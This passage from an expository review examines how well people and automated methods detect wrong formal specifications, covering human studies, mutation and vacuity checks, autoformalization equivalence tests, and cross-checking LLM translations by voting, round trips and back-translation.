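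On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the rules in the collection were valid.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, if a rule requires the agent to fetch the flag in time but doesn't mention the red agents, a reader can easily imagine a route around them and approve the rule, even though the rule also allows a route straight into them.

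Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the notation alone doesn't explain the result. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. However, the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

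In a follow-up experiment, also in a paper called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people check the rules more carefully. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game. Some only judged the rules, while others had to draw routes first. Calling a rule valid required three routes that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one that obeyed it and lost. For some of the people drawing routes, software rejected any route that broke the rule.

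Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. There were now only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the result isn't an improvement on the earlier 45%. People who drew routes took about twice as long as those who didn't. They scored 66% without feedback and 67% with it, against 62% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely.

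The routes help to explain why drawing them had so little effect. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that followed it than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. Some who rejected the rule were right for a bad reason, because the losing route they drew was one the rule already forbade. One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

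### The same bias in ordinary code

Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find, but a later study found a similar bias with notation its participants regularly used. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Assertions are checks on a function's output, written in Python itself. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better. The experiment was designed to test the effect of comments, so the comparison between correct and incorrect assertions was exploratory, but the gap is large.

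The biggest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion forgot to remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion demands two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong. The correct assertion, which 92% accepted, was:

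`all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))`

The assertion requires every item in the result `ret` to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. Like the GPT-4 contract that Lahiri describes for the same task, it lets an empty result pass. The study defined "correct" to mean only that an assertion never rejects a right answer, so the programmers who accepted this one were counted as right. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people notice that a specification is too strong.

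Kaufman and Murali also tested whether people notice when a specification is too weak. They asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion described the function, then compared the ratings for correct assertions with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, where 1 would mean that the ratings and the measure put the assertions in the same order. Kaufman and Murali conclude that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but a correlation this low suggests that programmers can't do it very well.

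Programmers took longer when they correctly rejected an assertion (123 seconds on average) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). When ten other programmers thought aloud, they often compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This works if a requirement is missing, but less well if the assertion combines all the right pieces in the wrong way.

### What exact symbols can guarantee

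Researchers often claim that rules in temporal logic are interpretable because each symbol has an exact meaning that a person can always put into words. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

People can miss what a rule allows even though its symbols have exact meanings. Someone can learn how chess pieces move in an afternoon and still not notice that a move loses the queen. To approve a rule for a robot, a person has to consider every behaviour the rule permits, including strange ones that no sensible person would choose.

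The experiments don't show that trained engineers would do as badly. Most participants in the game experiments were new to the logic, had one session to learn it and had little to lose from a wrong answer. Siu and colleagues therefore don't apply their figures directly to real robots. Hurley and colleagues still think an accuracy of 60–70% would be unacceptable in most real uses of automation. The programmers' results suggest that familiar notation wouldn't remove the bias.

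Exact meanings are more useful to a computer than to a person. Winning the game had an exact definition, so software could have found a losing plan that the rule permitted, if one existed. The researchers used the game as a stand-in for goals that only a person can judge, such as completing a task safely. For those goals, a computer can still find behaviours that the rule permits, but a person has to judge which ones are bad.

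### Languages that read like English

As a remedy, *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) proposes a "formal query language" close enough to English that people who know no programming language can check it against their intent. The paper also acknowledges the risk that users will wrongly believe a query matches what they want.

The evidence so far doesn't favour this remedy. English text didn't significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment, and familiar words can bring the wrong meanings with them. Some of the students in Greenman and colleagues' surveys used Electrum, a language that replaces the symbols of temporal logic with words such as `always` and `until`. It used `after` for "in the next state", so `after Red` meant that the red light would be on next. In English, "after" normally connects two events, and some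 students wrote it that way. For a light that goes off and then on again, one wrote:

`always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)`

Electrum accepted this because it inserted an "and" between any two terms separated only by a space. The resulting formula requires the red light to be on and off at the same time, which is impossible. The next version of the course used the name `next_state` instead, which seems to have helped. The maintainers of Alloy, the language that Electrum extends, also agreed to insert the "and" only at line breaks.

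Asking people whether they understand a specification is a poor way to find out. In a user study of *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for existing programs, 17 trained students rated its specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the code and for capturing what it was meant to do. Kaufman and Murali found that programmers' confidence didn't predict their accuracy, so the students' high ratings don't show that they would have noticed a mistake.

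English comments on the assertions didn't improve the programmers' accuracy overall either, even when the comments were exact. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Back-translations written by language models could mislead people in the same way, because a person may check the explanation and miss what it omits.

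### Examples and questions

People may do better if they can show what they want. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared two ways of telling a machine how to arrange objects. People either stated the rules in a formal language or gave examples from which the machine inferred them. Demonstrations had an advantage over direct specification, and people who described their wishes in ordinary English often left requirements out. However, arranging objects is easy to demonstrate, and it would be much harder to demonstrate every way a refund might go wrong.

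A tool can also generate examples from a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which lets a user write a formula, look at behaviours that illustrate it, and revise it if they aren't what the user intended. Its developers used it to translate dangerous traffic situations from a standard for automated driving into formulas, and found it useful even though they already knew logic. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own experience, not a controlled test.

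Examples might still help despite Hurley and colleagues' result, because their participants had to invent the routes themselves, and most people think of ordinary cases first. A computer can search for edge cases. Signal temporal logic suits this because it can measure how close a behaviour comes to breaking a rule, so a tool could show a car that obeys a distance rule by only a centimetre. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people such cases but haven't tested the idea. The programmers who thought aloud used counterexamples when they believed an assertion was wrong, usually to confirm that suspicion. Examples chosen by a computer could help people who don't yet suspect a mistake.

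A computer could also find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For the visitor rule, the programmer had to think of these cases unaided. For the light that should be on in exactly one state, a tool could compare the wrong formula with the correct one and find the sequence on, off, on, then off for good. It could then display the question "May the light come on twice?", which the user could answer without knowing any logic. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest having people choose between several specifications instead of approving one, since a person who has to choose can't simply say yes.

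TiCoder, an experimental tool described by Lahiri, works in a similar way for ordinary programs. A language model writes candidate programs and tests from the user's request, and the user narrows down the candidates by judging whether the tests show the right behaviour. In a 2024 study of 15 programmers by Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues, those using this approach were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly and reported less mental effort. The study was small and involved ordinary code, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well for a robot's safety rules. But it tested people's judgements instead of asking whether they liked the tool, and it found an improvement, which the experiments with English text, comments and hand-drawn routes did not.

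Each question takes some of the user's time, so Lahiri wants tools to choose the questions that settle the most. A user may still answer carelessly, or may not have decided what they want. A tool that looks for disagreements can also find them only among the candidates it has. If every candidate had allowed the light to come on twice, the tool would not have asked about it.

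## How can tests and proofs expose a wrong specification?

When a TiCoder user approves a test, the test pairs an input with an output that a person has judged correct, so a computer can reuse it. People can give a computer only parts of their intent, such as a few correct answers, a formal statement that an expert trusts, or a list of facts that should follow from the specification. Software can then compare a specification with those parts, sometimes before anyone has written a program.

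### Right answers and altered ones

Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a non-empty list, and the specification is "the result is at least every element". For the input [3, 1, 2], it accepts the right answer, 3. To find out whether it rejects wrong answers, a tester alters the right one, and each altered answer is a mutant. The specification rejects the mutants 0 and 2, which are smaller than 3, but accepts 4, so it is too weak. Adding the clause "the result is in the list" fixes this:

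| Specification | 3 (right) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least every element | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| In the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Both clauses | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Equal to the first element | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The specification in the last row is wrong, but it passes every test on [3, 1, 2] because the largest element happens to come first. Testing it on [1, 3, 2] exposes the error, since it rejects the right answer, 3, and accepts 1.

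Lahiri describes how to turn such a table into two measurements. One is whether the specification accepts the right output in every test. If it doesn't, it is too strong, unless the test itself is wrong. The other is the share of mutants that it rejects:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mutants rejected}}{\text{mutants tried}}$$

A low score suggests that the specification is too weak. "At least every element" and "in the list" both score 2/3 although they have different faults, so checking which mutants each one accepted helps identify the fault. A person also needs to check the accepted mutants because some tasks have several right answers. If someone asks for any shortest route between two towns, an altered route may be just as short. A faithful specification will then accept it and score below 1.

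The score depends heavily on which mutants the tester chooses. If the tester had tried only 0 and 2, "at least every element" would have scored 1, and with only 4, 5 and 6 it would have scored 0. Lahiri wants mutants to resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make. For this task, those include returning the last element, 2, or the smallest, 1. The weak specification rejects both, so a tester who used only natural mistakes would have missed its fault. Missing it matters most when a machine generates programs until one passes, because that program may be wrong in an unnatural way.

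Mutants can also be whole programs. Endres and colleagues used faulty programs written by language models to evaluate specifications in mainstream languages. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), also by Lahiri, explains that this doesn't extend easily to a language like Dafny, whose contracts may contain "for every" or mention variables that exist only for the proof, so a computer can't simply run them. The paper instead fixes the input and output of a test and uses software to reason about whether the contract allows them, which requires no program.

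Lahiri tried this on about 150 Dafny specifications that people had already labelled, most of them written by GPT-4. The automatic scores agreed closely with the labels. They also revealed five mistakes that the human reviewers had missed: three wrong labels and two specifications that copying errors had made inconsistent. This method exposed the fault in GPT-4's contract for finding shared items, which an empty result satisfies.

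### Checking for vacuity

A vacuity check usually takes a specification and a system that satisfies it, and looks for parts of the specification that made no difference to the result. It doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers.

Suppose a system satisfies `G (request → F answer)`, which requires an answer at or after every request. The tool replaces `F answer` with `false` and checks the system again. The new formula, `G (request → false)`, is true only if no request ever arrives. If the system satisfies this too, it passed the original check vacuously. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the general method as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if made stronger.

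In 1997 Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's environment. The figure summarizes one laboratory's experience with hardware in the 1990s, so it is no guide to the rate today. But these were professional engineers, and without a check for vacuous passes, the tool would have reported each of those specifications as a success.

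Program verifiers use a similar trick. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for one such tool, describes adding the claim `assert false` to the end of each rule. No program can satisfy that claim, so the verifier should report a failure. If it reports success, no input reaches the end of the rule. Certora warns that this usually results from a combination of requirements. For example, one precondition might require a list of at least two items in strictly increasing order, while another requires the first and last items to be equal. Each is reasonable alone, but no list can satisfy both.

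A specification can also be checked without a system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if it can be changed into a simpler, equivalent one. For example, `G (request → F answer) ∧ G answer` is equivalent to `G answer`, because a system that is always answering also answers every request. The redundant half may be deliberate, like the extra words in "a cat, not a dog", or the author may have intended something else by one of the halves.

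None of these checks would catch the weak specification of the largest element. The condition "at least every element" is easy to meet or break, so it isn't vacuous, but it still allows 4 as an answer. Certora says a vacuity check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, and recommends testing with mutants instead.

### Comparing with a trusted statement

If an expert has already written a formal version of the task, a prover can compare a new version with it. Suppose the expert specified the largest element as "the last item after sorting the list into increasing order", and the new version requires a result that is "at least every element" and "in the list". A prover can show that the two versions allow the same result for every non-empty list. If the new version omitted "in the list", the input [3, 1, 2] with the output 4 would show that the versions differ, because only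 the new version would accept it.

This is harder for mathematical theorems. Unlike a contract, which is true of some outputs and false of others, a theorem is always true, and in ordinary logic any two true statements are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, proves both, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the first and proving the second on its own. A useful test therefore has to limit how the prover can derive one statement from the other.

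Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) introduced such a test, called BEq+, in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*. It assumes one statement and tries to derive the other with a short, fixed list of Lean's automatic proof methods, then swaps them and tries again. In each direction, it first looks for a one-step proof that uses the assumed statement. If that fails, it tries to match the two conclusions and prove any remaining conditions. If that also fails, it derives the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate result and tries to finish the proof from there. BEq+ accepts a translation only if both directions succeed.

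The published version of the paper, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025), describes a dataset for testing such methods. The dataset, ProofNetVerif, has 3,752 examples, each with an English statement, a trusted Lean version, a machine's translation and a human verdict on whether the translation is right. People judged 1,142 of the translations correct. BEq+ rarely accepted a wrong one, but it missed more than half of the right ones, especially when the statements were long:

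| Length of the trusted version | Accepted translations that were right | Right translations that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 115 characters | 97.1% | 62.5% |
| 115 to 165 characters | 99.2% | 41.0% |
| Over 165 characters | 100% | 29.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 48.3% |

BEq+ is more useful for comparing translation systems than for judging one translation. Poiroux and colleagues used human judgments and BEq+ to rank 65 combinations of model and method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.872, where 1 would mean identical order. Ranking the systems by how often Lean found their output well formed gave a correlation of only 0.560 with the human ranking. But BEq+ underestimates the accuracy of most systems. For one system, people judged 45.1% of the translations correct, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%.

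The comparison also assumes that the trusted version is right. Poiroux and colleagues checked the 371 formal statements in ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate exercises, and found mistakes in 118 of them. They read every statement and searched by computer for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. They also had an automatic prover attempt the exercises and studied its proofs, since a suspiciously short proof may rely on a mistake in the statement. They repeated these checks three times.

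### When a better prover makes the test worse

BEq+ sometimes proves a statement without using the one it assumed. In an example from Poiroux and colleagues, the trusted version is that if one whole number divides another among the Gaussian integers, an extension of the whole numbers, it also does so among the whole numbers. The machine's translation is only that if $a$ divides $b$, then $a$ divides $b$. BEq+ accepted the pair because each statement is easy to prove on its own.

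Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, collected 50 pairs of unrelated statements that Lean could prove, such as "$n$ times 1 is $n$" paired with a claim that any piece of text equals itself. BEq+ accepted 94–96% of the pairs as equivalent. They also added stronger provers to BEq+ and ran it on the 2,236 pairs labeled as different in ProofNetVerif. The original version accepted 2 of them, a version with a better search program accepted 4, and a version with a language model accepted 16. Even 16 is under 1% of the pairs, so BEq+ seldom accepts an ordinary translation error. But the stronger provers increased the number of wrong acceptances, although they should make a test more reliable.

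Li and colleagues respond by restricting which proofs count. Their method accepts two statements as equivalent only if each can be turned into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. A program checks the finished proof, so a better prover can find more proofs without loosening the standard. On the original ProofNetVerif labels, their search found slightly more of the equivalent pairs than BEq+ did and wrongly accepted none of 832 pairs, while BEq+ wrongly accepted 8.

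They also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write proofs for 104 pairs that they consider different. Under two of their four prompts, Lean accepted its proofs in both directions for about two pairs in five, and their program rejected every one. The rejections are less impressive than they sound, because Li and colleagues' own tools had helped choose the pairs. Almost all of the 104 come from a review in which they changed 102 human labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". A person made each final decision, but they had reviewed 88 of those 102 pairs because their tools didn't accept them.

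Yu and colleagues instead compare the two statements' assumptions and their conclusions separately. This rejects all 50 unrelated pairs, but it also treats "if P, then Q" and "if not Q, then not P" as different, though most mathematicians would consider them the same claim. Of the pairs the researchers counted as equivalent in their own audit, the method classified almost a third as different.

The human labels also depend on how strictly equivalence is judged. Yu and colleagues dispute 340 of the 1,127 "equivalent" labels they examined. In one disputed pair, both statements say that 8 divides $n^2-1$ when $n$ is odd, but one covers only the natural numbers and the other includes negative integers. Whether this difference is a mistake depends on what the English statement was for. BEq+ looks better under the stricter labels, since it accepts 60.7% of the remaining pairs and only 2.4% of the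 disputed ones.

### Checking what follows

People often want a translation because they have no trusted formal version, so they have nothing to compare the translation with. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) propose a check that starts from the English alone. They judge a formula by what follows from it and what it follows from, as in Peregrin and Svoboda's criteria.

A language model reads the English and writes a set of related statements, called probes, predicting how each should relate to the original. The probes target particular kinds of mistake, such as a missing assumption or quantifiers in the wrong order. A model then translates the probes into Lean, and a prover tries to show that the candidate formula implies the probe or the reverse, spending up to 30 seconds on each question. The results form the candidate's provability fingerprint, and the more it differs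 from the predicted pattern, the lower the candidate's score. The prover checks both directions because a formula that is too strong still implies every statement it should, and a formula that is too weak can still be proved from every statement that should imply it.

One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a highest value. The set must also be non-empty, just as a list must be to have a largest element. A translation that omits this condition is false, and a probe about the empty set would expose the error.

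Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method catches 89.6% of wrong translations while flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model that judges translations directly catches 63.3% at the same rate of false alarms. In their detailed results, type-checking, in which Lean checks only that a statement is well formed, catches 11.4%. Their abstract gives 41.2% for type-checking, but the detailed results list that figure for a method that flags any statement the prover can't prove.

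Most of the evidence in this workshop paper comes from a benchmark that Mohammad and Sheikh built themselves. They made the wrong translations by applying fixed rules for four kinds of mistake, and the probes target the same four kinds. They report 2,183 pairs in the benchmark, but their breakdown adds up to 2,132. A smaller but fairer test used 384 translations written by a model. In that test, the method agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than the model judge did (0.58).

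A deeper problem is that the fingerprints rely on the same notion of implication that makes all theorems equivalent. Suppose a translator swaps the quantifiers in the example, so the statement becomes "for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high." The swapped statement is trivially true, since one can choose the same point twice. The wrong translation and the right one are therefore both theorems, so each implies exactly the probes that Lean can prove anyway, and a perfect prover would give them identical fingerprints.

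Such cases seem to be common in the benchmark. If only 41.2% of the wrong translations were unprovable, more than half were true. A method that followed the definition exactly, with correct predictions, could not catch those, yet the reported detection rate is 89.6%. The time limit may explain the difference. A trivial statement does not help prove a difficult probe, so the prover runs out of time, and the software may count the timeout as a mismatch. If so, the method works partly because its prover is weak. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve the method, but the experience with BEq+ suggests otherwise.

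### The learnability theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh also prove that a modest number of probes is enough to learn which translations are right. The argument is simple. If each probe has at least a probability $\alpha$ of exposing an error, the chance that $k$ independent probes all miss it is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^k$$

For the hardest of the four kinds of mistake to catch, they estimate that $\alpha$ is 0.31, so 15 probes bring the chance of missing it below 1%. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ stays above some minimum greater than zero for every error a translator might make. That assumption is the hardest part to justify, and the estimates cover only four known kinds of mistake on one benchmark. The theorem also defines a "right" translation as one that is provably equivalent to the original, so if the original statement is provable, every other provable statement counts as a right translation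 of it.

The prover is another weak point. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that it fails on about 7% of the probes it should be able to settle, and their guarantee for catching a single kind of error falls by 0.07 for every probe. With 15 probes the deduction is 1.05, more than the whole guarantee, so the theorem no longer shows that the method works well, though it may.

One of their case studies shows how the assumption can hide an error. The original English theorem is that a homomorphism of groups (a map that preserves their operation) never sends two different items to the same place if it has a trivial kernel, meaning that it sends only the neutral item to the neutral item. The translation replaces groups with monoids, which are like groups except that items need not have inverses. It passed all the probes. Mohammad and Sheikh class the change as a difference of convention, which they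 say probes can't detect, and they warn that such changes could contaminate libraries of theorems. A separate test, which compares the kinds of object in the formula with those the English suggests, did flag it. But the change is more than a difference of convention, because the claim is false for monoids. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 upwards, combined by addition, to the numbers 0 and 1, combined by taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, so only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1. This counterexample would have made a good probe, but nobody had thought of it.

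### Refuting and confirming

One accepted answer that a person judges wrong is enough to show that a specification is wrong. Passing every check is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the specification agrees with the tests, reference or probes that somebody supplied. A proof of equivalence to the reference covers every input, but Li and colleagues point out that a translation that copies a mistake in the reference will still pass.

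Suppose someone has a list of daily temperature changes and asks for the largest. The specification with both clauses passes every test on [3, 1, 2] and similar lists, isn't vacuous, and matches the expert's version. But if the list is [−8, 3, 1], the specification requires 3, while the person may have wanted −8, the biggest change in either direction. The checks would reveal this only if somebody included a list with a negative number and asked the person for the answer.

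## Can AI translations be checked against each other?

When nobody has a trusted version of a specification, an easy alternative is to have AI models translate the request several times and compare the results. If the translations are formal, a solver can often prove whether they are equivalent. However, models tend to make the same mistakes, and the comparison won't detect an error that all the translations share.

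### Voting

The simplest method is to group equivalent translations and accept the largest group. Dai and colleagues give an example where this fails. The task is to find the largest index at which a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting from 0, because the only drop is from 6 to 0.

The language model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications of this task. Five were correct, but eight were too weak because they all allowed the answer −1 for every list. Voting picks the group of eight, so a program that never compares the first two numbers would satisfy the accepted specification, even though it wrongly returns −1 for the list above.

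Suppose someone instead draws two specifications independently at these rates and accepts them if they agree. Among pairs that agree on one of these two readings, the share that agree on the wrong one is

$$\frac{(8/30)^2}{(8/30)^2+(5/30)^2}=\frac{64}{89}\approx 72\%$$

Requiring three specifications to agree makes it worse, at 512 in 637, or about 80%. Collecting more votes doesn't help either, because a larger sample only makes the model's most common reading more certain to win.

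Voting is still better than accepting everything a model writes. Dai and colleagues tested it on HumanEval+, a collection of short programming tasks, and on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems from programming competitions. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in their tests and rejected every faulty program they tried. On HumanEval+, 18% of the specifications that GPT-5.4 mini wrote were correct, compared with 36% of those that voting accepted. But across the three model settings in the study, voting accepted a specification for 73% of the tasks, while the models' drafts included a correct one for only 39%.

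### Round trips

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use one translation to test another. A model formalises a request, translates the formula back into English, and then formalises that English without seeing the original request. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent:

$$\text{request} \to \varphi_1 \to \text{English} \to \varphi_2 \qquad\qquad \varphi_1 \equiv \varphi_2\ ?$$

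This check can easily miss an error in the first step. Suppose the office manager's rule is that a member of staff must escort every visitor except in the lobby, and $\varphi_1$ leaves out the exception. The back-translation correctly describes the formula as "a member of staff must escort every visitor", and the model correctly formalises that sentence. The formulas match, but both are too strong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an omission repeated in both formulas. If the last two steps were perfect, every $\varphi_1$ would pass, because those steps don't use the original request.

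The check may still provide some evidence, since a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues tried the check on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas were equivalent for 45–66% of the rules, depending on the model and the statute. When they differed, a model judged which step was the first to go wrong and tried to repair it, up to three times. These repairs raised the share of rules with equivalent formulas to 78–86%, and to 91–95% when Claude diagnosed GPT's mistakes.

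These increases are weaker evidence about $\varphi_1$ than they seem. For the traffic rules, Claude blamed one of the last two steps in about three-quarters of its diagnoses, and repairing those steps does not change $\varphi_1$.

As a separate test, a smaller language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. Across all versions of the experiment, it classed 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory when the formulas matched, and 28% when they didn't. A faithful translation is therefore more likely when the formulas match, but not by much, and the smaller model also makes mistakes on legal text.

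Dai and colleagues found that the benefit of round trips depended on the model. On LiveCodeBench, round trips raised the share of correct specifications from 9% to only 11% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 28% to 41% for Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning. Voting did better for both models.

### Blind back-translation

A back-translation is more useful if somebody compares it with the original request. In claimcheck, a tool built by Amster and colleagues, one model describes a specification in English without access to the request, and another compares the description with the request without access to the specification. For the contract that removes the wrong end of an array, the first model described the result as containing every element except the last. The second model could then detect the mismatch with a request to remove the front element. A model that reads the request first is biased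 toward interpreting the contract as removing the front element, and may overlook the wrong index.

To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each pairing a request with a specification in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). The requests come from textbook programs and mathematics competitions. Most of the unfaithful pairs come from altering a correct specification, for example by negating it, changing a number or replacing "every" with "some". A judge could therefore do well by noticing signs of editing, without understanding either text.

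Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 controls, which are specifications they had edited without changing the meaning, for example by adding "and true" to a statement or inserting a double negation. A judge that rejects everything that looks edited will wrongly reject these. For Dafny and Lean, software proved each control equivalent to its original. For the other two languages, a general logical argument shows that each kind of edit preserves meaning.

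The main measure is macro recall, which averages the percentage of faithful specifications that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it rejects. A judge that accepted everything would score 50.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless edits and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
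| claimcheck, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, shown both texts | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

claimcheck beats a single call to the same judge, even when that judge gets the same list of hints. Most of the gain comes from accepting more of the faithful specifications. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, while the single judge with hints rejected 95.9%. For someone whose main worry is accepting a bad specification, the method with the lower average is better there.

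Hiding the request from the first model seems to help. When Amster and colleagues showed that model the request, claimcheck rejected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful specifications.

But a better judge can make back-translation unnecessary. Gemini 3.7 Flash, shown both texts in a single call, did better than claimcheck with Claude on three of the four languages. With the list of hints, Gemini scored within a point of its score with back-translation. Weaker judges gained up to 27 points from back-translation. These comparisons between judges used a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification, so nobody has yet reported whether the fully blind version would help a strong judge.

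The mistakes in the benchmark are also easier to catch than many real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful specifications simply negate the original. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, which used Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Back-translation scored 0.65 and a direct judge scored 0.85, on a measure where 1 is perfect.

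Translating a formula into English can also hide an error by making an exact statement ambiguous again. For example, `Pump U Stop` wrongly requires somebody to press the stop button eventually, but a model might translate it as "the pump runs until somebody presses stop". That matches the engineer's request, so the comparison would miss the error.

### Two deliberately different languages

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having a model write the specification in two formal languages that divide the task differently. They call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. Software generates a new pair for each task.

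The method starts with ten draft specifications from the model and cuts them into fragments in two different ways. Each way produces a new language whose words are the fragments. Suppose one draft is "if $p$, then $q$". The first language might have one word for "if $p$, then …" and another for $q$, so the draft takes two words. The second might have separate words for "if …, then …", $p$ and $q$, so the draft takes three. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every draft, but no draft has the same structure in both.

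The model then writes ten specifications in each language. Software expands them into ordinary logic and accepts a specification only if it is provably equivalent to one written in the other language. The words in these languages come from all the drafts, so the model can reuse a good fragment of a bad draft. In the example about the last drop in a list, wrong specifications already contained the pieces of the right one, and this method accepted the right one.

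Averaged over the three model settings, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was higher in relative terms than with the best competing method, by 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. As with claimcheck, weaker models gained more. On LiveCodeBench, the share rose from 26% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 58% to 64% for Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning. On HumanEval+, round trips did slightly better for Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning, at 71% against 69%.

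The method also leaves most tasks unanswered. It accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in HumanEval+ and 9% of those in LiveCodeBench. Accepting none was often right, because the drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, respectively. Leaving a task for a person is safer than accepting a wrong specification, which may let a faulty program through.

Dai and colleagues also measured whether using two languages reduced shared mistakes. When two specifications were both wrong, they were equivalent 25.2% of the time if the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and 21.9% of the time if it wrote them in different contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Most of the shared mistakes therefore remained on the easier tasks. Both specifications come from the same drafts by the same model, and in most cases where the method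 accepted a wrong specification, none of the drafts was right.

### Three models and one policy

Using different models can also reduce shared mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Amazon that checks statements, such as a chatbot's answers, against a company's written policy. The system formalises the policy in advance, then translates each answer several times and cross-checks the translations.

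An, Bayless and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper that three models each translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion, such as "the passenger was denied boarding" and "the passenger can have a refund". By default, the system approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the premise and the policy.

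They tested the system on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each three times:

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 317 of 1,131 | 169 of 1,131 |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 27 of 558 | 10 of 558 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Requiring agreement removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the right ones, and about one in 18 of the remaining approvals was still wrong. An and colleagues report this as an increase in "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%.

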